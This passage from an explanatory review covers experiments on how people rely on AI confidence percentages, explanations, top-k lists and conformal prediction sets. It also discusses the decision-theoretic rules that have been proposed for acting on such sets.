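Written explanations did not have this effect. Average confidence was 5.7 or 5.8 whether people saw reasons for the verdict, reasons for the AI's uncertainty or no explanation. People did not rely on the percentages alone. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, presumably because most of them read the source documents.

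Cohen and colleagues found the opposite pattern for explanations in an earlier part of their study, in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50% and left confidence about the same. Adding an explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy barely changed, at 49%. One possible reason is that the fact-checkers could check each explanation against the documents, while the puzzle solvers had nothing similar to check theirs against.

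Showing an AI's probabilities can also make people less confident. In the 2023 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, people who saw only the ranked labels were more confident if they rated their own knowledge of plants or animals highly. Among people who also saw probabilities, confidence hardly varied with this rating. The researchers' statistical model for animal photographs implies that probabilities raised confidence by about 12 points among people with the lowest knowledge rating and lowered it by about 8 points among those with the highest.

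The drop among self-described experts seems appropriate, because people who rated their knowledge highly were not consistently more accurate. The rise among novices is harder to judge, since the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy for animals. People rated their knowledge after finishing the task, so seeing the probabilities may have changed how knowledgeable they felt. The same result for plants did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

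People can also give the AI's confidence too little weight. In the first experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, with GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability on screen. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had information that the estimate did not reflect. But when it was above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better by following the AI. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had always followed the AI.

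The main reason seems to be that people were too sure of their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people judged some statements with the AI's percentage and others without it. From the results, they estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's percentage would add only 0.1 points. These estimates depend on a model of how people combine information, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. They also note that an earlier study found the reverse in radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI's.

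This kind of underreaction does more harm as AI systems improve. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86% of a sample of the statements correctly by itself when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who saw its percentages and made the final decision would be right only 83% of the time, assuming they responded to those percentages as people did to GPT-4o's.

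### Less checking when the AI is confident

People can also use a percentage to decide where to spend their time. In the first experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as almost certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. Some of this difference probably arose because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people.

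The second experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because the same people judged statements with and without the AI's percentage. With the percentage, they took 44.6 seconds on average instead of 48.3, and clicked the search link for 37% of statements instead of 42%. The time fell by about 7 seconds when the AI put the chance that a statement was true above 75%, but by only 1 second when it put the chance between 25% and 75%.

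The lost effort did little damage. The researchers estimate that people's own information became noticeably worse only for statements that the AI rated as probably false, where the chance that it pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. On average, the benefit of seeing the AI's percentage was larger than this loss, and accuracy was 72.3% with it and 68.9% without. But the AI's percentages were calibrated. If an AI displays high confidence in wrong answers, people will probably do the least checking on the answers that most need it.

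Explanations can reduce checking too. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of the people who saw only a verdict and a percentage opened every source document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also read an explanation.

People may not notice how much they rely on AI or whether it saves them work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people with optional AI help used it on 47% of tasks, while participants who were asked how they would prefer to work said they would use it on 33%. The researchers found no evidence that the AI help saved time or effort.

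### Overestimating one's own work with AI

The experiments with percentages mostly asked people how confident they were in each answer. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, also asked people to estimate their total score. They gave 246 people 20 LSAT logic problems, with ChatGPT beside each one. People had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem and could then answer as they liked.

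On average, people solved 13.0 problems (65%) but believed they had solved 16.5 (82.5%), so they were overconfident by about 18 percentage points. They did better than the 3,543 people in an earlier study, who averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, but slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.7.

Only part of this overestimation came from using AI. People guessed that they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, about two more than the earlier group had solved. By this rough comparison, they would have overestimated themselves by two problems without AI, compared with three and a half with it. Much of the difference may have come from overrating ChatGPT, which they thought would have solved 17.7 problems by itself. Before they started, they had expected to solve 16.0 with its help, so using it did not correct their expectations. People who reported more technical knowledge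 of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, in which they paid participants for accurate self-assessment and included a comparison group without AI. In the 2023 image experiment, however, seeing the AI's ranking reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 7 points to 3, because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

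People were also only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, averaging 82 and 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. If one right and one wrong answer from the same person were picked at random, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 people, this figure was 50% or lower.

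## Three fixed suggestions against a list that grows with the AI's uncertainty

An AI system can also show its uncertainty without percentages by varying how many answers it lists. It would give one suggestion for a clear photograph of a coyote and two or three for a blurred one. The user would also see fewer unlikely answers included only to fill the list than with a top-k list.

Conformal prediction sets the length of each list using calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that the designers kept out of the system's training. The designers choose how often they will accept a list that misses the right answer, then use the calibration cases to find the matching cutoff for including an answer in the list.

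### How conformal prediction sets the length

The simplest version has three steps:

1. Score each calibration case as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. If it gave the right animal 90%, the score is 0.10. A high score means that the system did badly on that case.
2. Sort the scores and take one of them as the threshold. With n calibration cases and an accepted error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), counting from the smallest and rounding up.
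3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, as 1 minus its probability, and list all the answers that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a wildlife project has nine calibration photographs, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, and accepts an error rate of 20%. The position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. Two new photographs then give these lists:

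| Photograph | Animal | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Coyote | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Blurred | Wolf | 0.35 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Blurred | Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Clear | Coyote | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Clear | Wolf | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
| Clear | Fox | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

In this example, the threshold amounts to listing every animal with a probability of at least 30%.

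An error rate of 20% calls for the eighth score out of nine because the new photograph counts as a tenth. Its right answer also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If the new photograph is no different in kind from the other nine, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It falls in one of the first eight places 80% of the time, and in exactly those cases the right answer is on the list. This argument does not require the system's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the lists get longer but still contain the right answer 80% of the time.

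Nine cases are enough for an illustration but not for real use. If many projects each calibrated on their own nine photographs, their coverage would average 80%, but with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 2,000 photographs each, the standard deviation would fall to about 1 point.

The simple version can also return an empty list when the user needs alternatives. If the system splits its probability evenly among four animals, each gets 25% and none reaches 30%. Other versions avoid this by scoring each answer on the total probability of the answers ranked above it, so an even split produces a long list.

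### What the coverage figure promises

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Calibrating on summer photographs and then using the system in winter would break this assumption, so coverage can fail on unfamiliar cases. Choosing cases by hand also breaks it. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller compared single suggestions with conformal sets in an earlier study, but they picked images to highlight cases where the single suggestion was wrong or the sets were small, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied.

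Even when the assumption holds, the chosen coverage is guaranteed only on average. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs were taken by day and 20 by night. If coverage is 85% by day and 60% by night, it is 80% overall. But a volunteer who works only on the night photographs would find the right animal missing from 40% of the lists. Designers can fix this by calibrating day and night separately, if they know in advance which groups matter. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

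A coverage figure also leaves users to decide which answer to choose. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of prediction sets for human decisions is still uncertain because it is unclear how coverage guarantees relate to decision makers' goals and strategies. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two idealised users at opposite extremes: an expert verifier, who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, so only coverage matters, and a random guesser, who picks any listed answer, so every extra entry does harm. Real people fall somewhere between the two, and finding out where requires an experiment.

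### Fixed and varying lists with the same coverage

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran such an experiment with 450 people from Prolific. Each person did one of three tasks:

- **ObjectNet:** name an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds.
- **GoEmotions:** choose the emotion that a Reddit comment expresses.
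- **Few-NERD:** say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company or a sports team.

For each task, 50 people had no AI help, 50 saw a top-3 list and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. After 20 practice examples, they each answered 50 questions, or 100 for ObjectNet. They could choose any of the 10 or 20 possible answers, whether or not it was on the list, and they learned the right answer after each question. People with more correct answers earned more money.

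To make the comparison fair, the researchers first measured how often the top-3 lists contained the right answer in the calibration data, then set the conformal error rate to match. They told both groups this coverage figure. Coverage was also close in the test data, though slightly higher for the top-3 lists in all three tasks.

| | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top answer is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
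| Coverage of top-3 lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Coverage of prediction sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of prediction sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given top-3 lists in every task. The next table gives each difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Values around 0.5 count as medium and values around 0.8 as large.

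| Accuracy comparison | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 list over no help | 0.3 (p = 0.1) | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 0.6 (p = 0.003) |
| Prediction set over no help | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Prediction set over top-3 list | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 0.7 (p < 0.001) |

On GoEmotions, the only task for which the paper gives exact averages, participants were 59.1% accurate with prediction sets and 55.4% accurate with top-3 lists. This difference (d = 0.4) amounts to about two more correct answers out of 50 with prediction sets.

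On ObjectNet, people given top-3 lists did not do significantly better than people given no help. The lists may still have helped, because a comparison of groups of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 or more. But people needed help least on this task. Even without AI, they were right more often than the AI's top answer was.

The evidence that prediction sets beat top-3 lists is fairly strong, mainly because three separate groups of people doing different tasks all showed it. The individual results for ObjectNet and GoEmotions are less secure. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which look only for an advantage in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, though all three would still be below 0.05. The researchers departed from their preregistered plans by using a simpler statistical test and by replacing a set of Twitter messages with Few-NERD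 after finding that many of the messages were not in English. Neither change looks like an attempt to get a better result.

### Time, and how often people chose from the list

The effect on speed was mixed. People with prediction sets were fastest on ObjectNet and Few-NERD, but people without AI were fastest on GoEmotions. Only the Few-NERD differences were significant, and they were large (d = 0.9 against both no help and top-3 lists). Top-3 lists did not significantly change response time in any task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a shortlist narrows the search but also takes time to read, and these effects can cancel out. They did not ask people how hard the task felt, so response time is the only indication of effort in this experiment.

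The researchers also counted how often people chose an answer that was on their list:

| | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage stated to participants | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Chose from the top-3 list | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Chose from the prediction set | 95% | 92% | 99% |

People with prediction sets followed them about as often as the stated coverage justified, while people with top-3 lists followed them slightly too often. The researchers suggest that varying a list's length may better show people when to trust it. There are simpler explanations for such small differences. The top-3 lists on GoEmotions contained the right answer 94.4% of the time in the test data, so people who chose from them 94% of the time did not follow them too often. A longer list is also more likely to include the answer a person would have given anyway.

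Even if people choose from the prediction set as often as it contains the right answer, they may not be rejecting the sets that lack it. On GoEmotions, people chose from the set 92% of the time but were correct only 59.1% of the time, so they picked a wrong answer from the set in at least about 33% of all cases. Only about 8% of the sets lacked the right answer, so most mistakes came from choosing a wrong answer when the right one was also in the set.

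### Why one-answer lists matter most

That problem disappears when the list has one entry, because the expert verifier and the random guesser then have nothing to choose between and do equally well. Cresswell and colleagues found that prediction sets helped people in harder cases too, but the sets had the largest advantage over the other displays, and saved the most time, when they contained a single answer.

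In the same cases, a top-3 list contained two filler entries. The researchers had also removed the order and showed no ranks or scores, so participants couldn't tell which entry was the AI's top choice. On GoEmotions, a random guesser with such a list would be right about 31% of the time and an expert verifier about 94%. The real participants were right 55.4% of the time.

Two follow-up tests with 150 more people support this explanation. In the first, the researchers kept the GoEmotions model and the target coverage but used a less efficient conformal method, which raised the average set size from 2.49 answers to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, compared with 55.4% for top-3 lists. They did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer sets had only one answer, so they more often got the longer sets, on which they did worse.

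The second test used a weaker model for ObjectNet, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the stronger model. The stronger model raised coverage by a similar amount for both displays, but accuracy rose much more for people with prediction sets than for people with top-3 lists. With the stronger model, many more prediction sets contained only one answer, while the top-3 lists still had three. As AI systems improve, prediction sets should become more like single suggestions, with alternatives only in the few cases that still need them.

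These follow-ups are only suggestive. The researchers did not plan them in advance and report no significance tests. The published margins imply a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference between the two GoEmotions conditions, so a drop of 2.2 points could be chance. The comparison by length is also hard to interpret because one-answer cases are easier, and people without AI did better on them too.

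Designers have started to aim for one-answer sets directly. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that balances the share of one-answer sets against average set length while keeping the promised coverage. This could make lists easier to use, but the coverage guarantee does not apply to the one-answer sets separately. A system with 90% coverage overall could be right in only 85% of its one-answer sets, and when one is wrong, the user has no alternative to consider.

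Lists that vary in length can also include unlikely suggestions. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of answers given by several experts. Three conformal methods, each applied to three models, reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### What the comparison leaves open

Cresswell and colleagues credit the improvement to the prediction sets being shorter on average and to their length indicating how uncertain the AI was. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both features changed together. An experiment that could is hard to design, since varying the length is what allows the lists to be shorter without losing coverage. The less efficient GoEmotions sets come closest to separating them. They averaged 2.77 answers, nearly as many as the top-3 lists,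 but still varied in length. Accuracy was only 1.5 points higher than with the top-3 lists, a difference well within what chance could produce. This gives little support to the idea that people benefit from the uncertainty signal by itself.

The lists of three were also unranked, so people couldn't tell which was the AI's top answer, as they could when a prediction set contained only one. With a ranked list, they could have taken the first answer whenever they had no strong view of their own. The results therefore show that prediction sets beat unranked lists of three, but the advantage over ranked lists might be smaller.

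The study also had no group that always saw one suggestion. This matters because the AI's top answer was more accurate than the people with prediction sets on two of the three tasks. On GoEmotions, it was right 67.2% of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than those people. On ObjectNet, people in all three groups did better than the AI. The display identified the AI's top answer only when the set had one entry, so the shortfall on GoEmotions cannot be attributed to people ignoring good advice.

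Part of the AI's lead may have come from having learned the datasets' labelling conventions. The GoEmotions and Few-NERD models were trained on labelled examples from the same datasets as the test questions, but the ObjectNet model was not. Whether a comment expresses "approval" or "admiration" is partly a matter of convention, and a newcomer can learn only some of that convention from 20 practice examples.

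The effect of prediction sets also varied widely by type of object, which the averages don't show. On ObjectNet, the AI was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people with prediction sets tended to do worse on these than people with no help. The AI did better than unaided people on backpacks, candles, sandals and some other objects, and people with prediction sets sometimes did better than either. Prediction sets can therefore mislead people about some types of object even if they include the right answer 94% of the time overall.

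The researchers did not ask people how confident they were in their answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether prediction sets narrow the calibration gap, or whether a one-answer set makes people overconfident when that answer is wrong. The psychology experiments on single explanations give some reason to worry about such overconfidence.

### Follow-up experiments

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets again with 600 new people and three new tasks: judging occupations from photographs, judging occupations from short biographies, and recognising emotions in recorded speech. The sets were designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time. They raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% to 63% in the biography and speech tasks, depending on whether the person described or speaking was a man or a woman.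 In the photograph task, the increases ranged from 6% to 34% across age groups, and only one was significant at the 5% level.

This supports the finding that prediction sets are better than no help. It does not repeat the comparison with a fixed list, because no group saw one. But another group saw variable lists made by a simpler method, which applies one cutoff to the AI's probabilities, set to give a certain average length. These lists helped people about as much as conformal sets did, though they have no formal coverage guarantee. In the speech task, for example, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 32% for female speakers and 30% for male speakers, compared with 34% and 36% for conformal sets. The varying length seems to be the useful feature, whatever method produces it.

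The study also better tests whether coverage or length matters more to the user. Some participants saw sets calibrated separately for each group, so that every group had nearly the same coverage. This required longer sets for groups that were hard for the AI and shorter ones for groups that were easy. In the speech task, the coverage of ordinary conformal sets differed by 3.9 points between male and female speakers, but their average length was almost the same, and people improved about equally on both. Separate calibration reduced the coverage difference to 0.6 points and increased the difference in length from 0.07 answers to 0.71. The odds of a correct answer then rose by 43% for female speakers but only 12% for male speakers.

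Across all tasks and displays, groups with shorter lists and more one-answer sets tended to gain the most, while differences in coverage did not predict who gained. This pattern is imprecise because it rests on only nine combinations of task and display, but it agrees with the earlier experiment. Adding answers to a list so that it includes the correct one more often can leave its user no better off. For photographs of older people, separately calibrated sets were associated with 9% lower odds of a correct answer than no help, although that result was not statistically significant.

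Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, extended this work to more datasets and methods by using language models in place of human participants. They too found that benefits were more equal when list lengths were equal, but often not when coverage was equal. Their simulated users reproduced the ranking of methods from the human experiments, so the simulation is useful for choosing between methods, but it doesn't measure how much real people would gain.

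In the closest recent test with professionals, *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 62 cardiologists interpreted heart recordings with simulated AI advice, given as either a single suggestion or a prediction set. Those who saw sets were significantly more accurate, particularly in complex cases (d = 0.53) and among those with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67). A single suggestion is most likely to be wrong in complex cases, so an expert who can recognise the right diagnosis has the most to gain from seeing alternatives in those cases.

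None of these follow-ups included a fixed list of three. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) did compare prediction sets with fixed lists. On easy images, people did at least as well with a single suggestion or a fixed-length list as with a prediction set.

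## Ten suggestions when the AI meets unfamiliar images

The same experiment gave a different result on harder images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Dongping Zhang, Angelos Chatzimparmpas and colleagues studied which display helps most when an AI system meets images unlike those its designers used to train and calibrate it. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution.

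They recruited 600 people through Prolific, excluded one, and divided the rest about equally among four displays:

- no suggestions;
- the AI's top label, with its score (the AI's own probability for that label);
- the AI's top ten labels, each with its score;
- a conformal prediction set with a target coverage of 95%, in the AI's order but without scores.

Each person labelled 16 images using the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Four were ordinary ImageNet photographs of the kind the AI had learned from. The researchers had corrupted the other 12 with severe blurring, artificial snow or frost. People who disagreed with the AI, or had no AI, could search the categories by keyword or browse them in a tree. Each person earned $4 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct label.

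Overall, people were right 41% of the time with no help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with prediction sets. Any AI help was therefore much better than none, but the type of display seems to have made little difference. For this mix of images, coverage, meaning how often the suggestions included the right label, was about 57% for one label, 77% for ten labels and 95% for prediction sets. Going from one label to a prediction set raised coverage by more than 35 points but accuracy by only 3.

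### One label did best on easy images and badly on hard ones

Large differences mostly cancel out in the overall averages. Zhang and colleagues called an image easy if the AI gave the right label a probability of at least about 49%, and hard otherwise. They also split the images by whether the prediction set was smaller or larger than usual for its group. The table shows accuracy on the corrupted images, with coverage in brackets.

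| Corrupted images | Average set length | No help | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 | about 38% | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

The no-help figure for easy images is calculated from the overall averages. It is almost the same as the average for the two hard groups, so "easy" and "hard" describe the AI's performance, not how difficult the images were for people.

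The definition also makes some of the reversal unavoidable. The AI's top label was right for all 20 easy corrupted images and only one of the 20 hard ones, so a single label was bound to do well in one group and badly in the other. Nobody could sort images this way in practice, because that requires knowing the right answer.

On easy images, the AI's top label was always correct, but people sometimes chose something else. This lowered accuracy by about 10 points for those who saw one label, 14 for those who saw ten, and 20 for those who saw prediction sets. More suggestions gave people more chances to abandon a right answer, yet people with prediction sets did worst even though half of the sets averaged only five labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores helped people find the right label in the list of ten. A label with a score above 49% stands out among ten, whereas the prediction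 sets ranked the labels without showing scores.

On the hard images with smaller sets, the order reversed. The single label was always wrong here, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. Their answers were also further from the right label on the category tree, an average of 6.2 steps away, compared with 5.7 with no help, 4.8 with ten labels and 4.2 with prediction sets.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found similar harm from wrong advice in other tasks. Misleading suggestions reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task, and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task.

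The better display for corrupted images therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. One label beat prediction sets by 10 points on easy images but lost to them by 19 on hard ones, averaged across the two hard groups. At those rates, prediction sets are better overall when more than about a third of the images are hard, and half of the images in the experiment were.

### Ten labels discouraged people from searching

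The most surprising result is that people shown ten labels did worse than people with no help on the hard images with larger sets. They were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 52.2%, even though they could ignore the list. They also did worse than people shown one label, although the ten labels included the right answer for two of the ten images and the single label was right for only one.

The list of ten labels seems to have kept people from finding answers they would otherwise have found. It lacked the right answer for eight of the ten images in this group, but that alone does not explain the lower accuracy, because people could still find the answer themselves. Their accuracy with the list was 30.1%, so they were right at most 38% of the time on those eight images, even if they got the other two wrong every time. People with no help must have been right at least 40% of the time on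 the same eight, even if they never missed the other two, and the real difference was probably much larger.

The researchers' records of where people got their answers fit this explanation. The table shows the share of people who chose all their answers from the display.

| Display | All 4 familiar images | All 12 corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 39% | 3% |
| Ten labels | 95% | 25% |
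| Prediction set | 90% | 48% |

The two columns are hard to compare because always choosing from the list is a stricter test over 12 images than over four. If everyone had been equally likely to choose from the list each time, the 25% for ten labels would mean that people did so for about nine in ten corrupted images, although the lists contained the right label for only seven in ten.

People who saw one label treated it more as a starting point. In their written comments, 60% described using the category tree to look for a better match, compared with 23% of those shown ten labels and 28% of those shown prediction sets. People look elsewhere when their only label is obviously wrong, but ten labels are more likely to include one that looks roughly right, especially for a blurred photograph, and people may settle for it.

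Even a list of two suggestions can hold people's attention in this way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's two leading answers to questions it was unsure about. Compared with no help, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. It also rose by 5.3 points when the AI was wrong, but that could easily have been chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

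Long lists also caused trouble on familiar images, even though they nearly always included the right label. The researchers calculated that when people given ten labels chose wrongly, the right label was on the list 80% of the time. The true share was probably higher. The lists covered 39 of the 40 familiar images and people were wrong 24% of the time, so about nine in ten mistakes must have happened with the right label on the list. By the same reasoning, the share for prediction sets was at least eight in ten, compared with the 60% given in the paper. People needed help telling the labels apart more than they needed lists with better coverage.

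### Length and coverage

Results on the familiar images suggest that shorter prediction sets are better. On hard familiar images whose sets averaged 8 labels, people with prediction sets were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for ten labels and 55.6% for one. The uncertainty ranges for neighbouring displays overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. When the sets averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy with them fell to 52.8%. Across all the familiar images, no display had a clear advantage. People were right 74% of the time with one label, 76% with ten and 73% with prediction sets, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

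The corrupted images did not follow this pattern. People did no worse with hard images whose sets averaged 91 labels than with those whose sets averaged 30. However, these were different photographs, and people with no help were also much more accurate on the ones with larger sets (52.2% against 23.6%). Compared with no help, the smaller prediction sets raised accuracy by more than 20 points, while the larger ones added nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show no suggestions at all for images like those with the larger sets. That would have spared people from reading 91 labels without lowering their accuracy.

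Each group contained only ten photographs, and the researchers do not know why unaided people did so well on one group. Their statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between photographs within a group. The uncertainty ranges therefore show how much the results might change if other people labelled the same images, but another ten blurred photographs could give quite different results. The overall advantage of prediction sets on corrupted images (63%, against 59% for both other displays) is based on 40 photographs, so it is more reliable than the result for any one group.

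The choice of photographs also favoured prediction sets. Corrupting images breaks the assumption behind the coverage guarantee. Across all the corrupted images the researchers made, the sets' coverage fell from 96% to an average of about 80%, but it was 95% for the 40 that people saw. Coverage for ten labels was 70% both across all the corrupted images and among those 40. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, writes in a blog post about the experiment, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), that the team would ideally have tested cases where the coverage claim was false, but would have had to cherry-pick images to find them.

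People rarely looked beyond long lists, so it matters whether a list includes the right label. Prediction sets included it for 90% of the hard corrupted images that people saw. For hard images in the wider collection, the figure must have been below 80%, since the sets would almost always include the right label for easy ones. Sets that missed the right label that often might have misled people, as the ten-label lists did. The experiment shows that a list can still help with unfamiliar images if it grows enough to include the right label, but leaves open what happens when the list grows and still misses it.

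Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the size of the benefit. They used 25,000 labelled images to calibrate the prediction sets, and they note that training the classifier on those images instead might have helped users more.

### What people would pay for each display

The researchers did not ask people how confident they were or how hard the task felt. The only indication of effort is time, and people with ten labels or prediction sets took slightly longer. To measure how much people valued the AI's help, the researchers asked people after the last image how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to have the same display for another 16 images of the same kind. The researchers compared these offers with how much more each group had earned than people with no help.

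| Display | Average offer | Median offer | Extra earnings | Average overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | $1.70 | $1.00 | $0.86 | $0.84 |
| Ten labels | $1.84 | $1.50 | $0.88 | $0.96 |
| Prediction set | $1.78 | $1.00 | $0.98 | $0.80 |

On average, people would have paid roughly twice what the display had earned them. They offered the most for ten labels, on average, and overvalued them the most, while prediction sets earned people the most and were overvalued the least. These differences between displays are well within what chance could produce, though they would fit the idea that a long list with scores feels more useful than it is.

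The medians also show less overbidding than the averages. Half of the people with prediction sets offered $1 or less, and the sets were worth almost exactly $1. A minority who offered much more, in some cases the full $8, pulled the averages up. The typical person clearly offered too much only with ten labels.

People could have made these offers without being too sure of the labels they chose. With $4 in bonuses available, an offer of $1.84 would make financial sense only if ten labels raised accuracy by 46 points, and they raised it by about 23. But people might have been paying to save effort, or they might have expected to do very badly alone, having never tried the task without AI. They could also have overvalued the display while knowing which of their answers were guesses.

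Zhang and colleagues also did not require anyone to pay. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a stricter method, in which people bid real money from a fixed sum for the chance to use an AI tool. In this kind of auction, a randomly drawn price decides whether a bidder gets the tool, and those who get it pay that price rather than their bid, so people do best by bidding exactly what they think the tool is worth. Zhang and colleagues' question gave people no such reason to answer carefully, and its scale, which ran up to $8, may have encouraged high answers.

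### What a prediction set leaves undecided

Suppose a person looking at a blurred photograph gets a list of 30 labels and learns that such lists contain the right answer 95% of the time. It is not obvious what they should do next. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is a problem with prediction sets in general, not just with how people read them, because a set and its coverage guarantee are not enough to determine which decision is best.

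They contrast this with calibrated probabilities, which do determine the best decision for anyone who wants the best result on average. Suppose the wildlife camera stands near a sheep farm. Sending a ranger costs $10, ignoring a wolf costs $100 in lost sheep, and ignoring a coyote costs nothing. If a calibrated system gives a 5% chance that the animal is a wolf, ignoring it costs $5 on average, so the volunteer should not send the ranger. At a 30% chance, ignoring it costs $30 on average, so the volunteer should send the ranger.

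A set that reads "coyote, wolf" could come from either case. The volunteer knows both animals are possible but not whether wolf is likely enough to justify $10. Stating the coverage does not help much, because coverage is an average over many sets and does not show how likely each animal is.

People who receive a set must therefore choose their own strategy for using it, and Hullman and colleagues describe several possibilities. In the image experiment, about 39% of people given prediction sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then checked them against their own judgement, 23% said they formed their own idea first, and 10% said they used the list only when they were stuck.

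Hullman argued in an earlier blog post, *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), that the value of a prediction set depends on the decision and on how people would make it without one. Comparing prediction sets with probabilities also has limits, because an AI system's scores may not be calibrated for unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues' ten-label list showed scores that were not recalibrated for corrupted images, so their experiment cannot settle the comparison. They suggest comparing prediction sets with recalibrated scores in future work.

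### Rules for acting on a set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) had partly answered the critique a month before it appeared, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result. But they prove that prediction sets suit people who want the highest minimum result they can guarantee with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

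Such people should use a max-min rule. For each action, they find the worst result that any answer in the set could bring, then choose the action whose worst result is least bad. With the set "coyote, wolf", ignoring the animal could cost $100 and sending the ranger would cost at most $10, so they send the ranger. Kiyani and colleagues show that no other rule offers a better guarantee to someone who knows only the set's average coverage. They also show how to build sets around the costs of a particular decision, so that they contain all the information this kind of decision maker needs.

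This rule gives people a definite way to use a set, but only for some decisions. It is useful when some action is reasonably safe whichever answer turns out to be right, such as sending a ranger or ordering another medical test. It does not help people name what is in a photograph. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every wrong label cost 25 cents, so when a set contained two or more labels, the worst result was the same for each and the rule gave no reason to choose one over another.

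The rule also ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, come closest to a direct reply to Hullman and colleagues, because they derive a rule for people who care about average losses. They assume that the right answer lies outside the set with probability at most α and ask how bad an action's average loss could then be:

worst average loss = worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it)

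The second part counts only if the loss outside is larger. The best action is the one with the smallest total.

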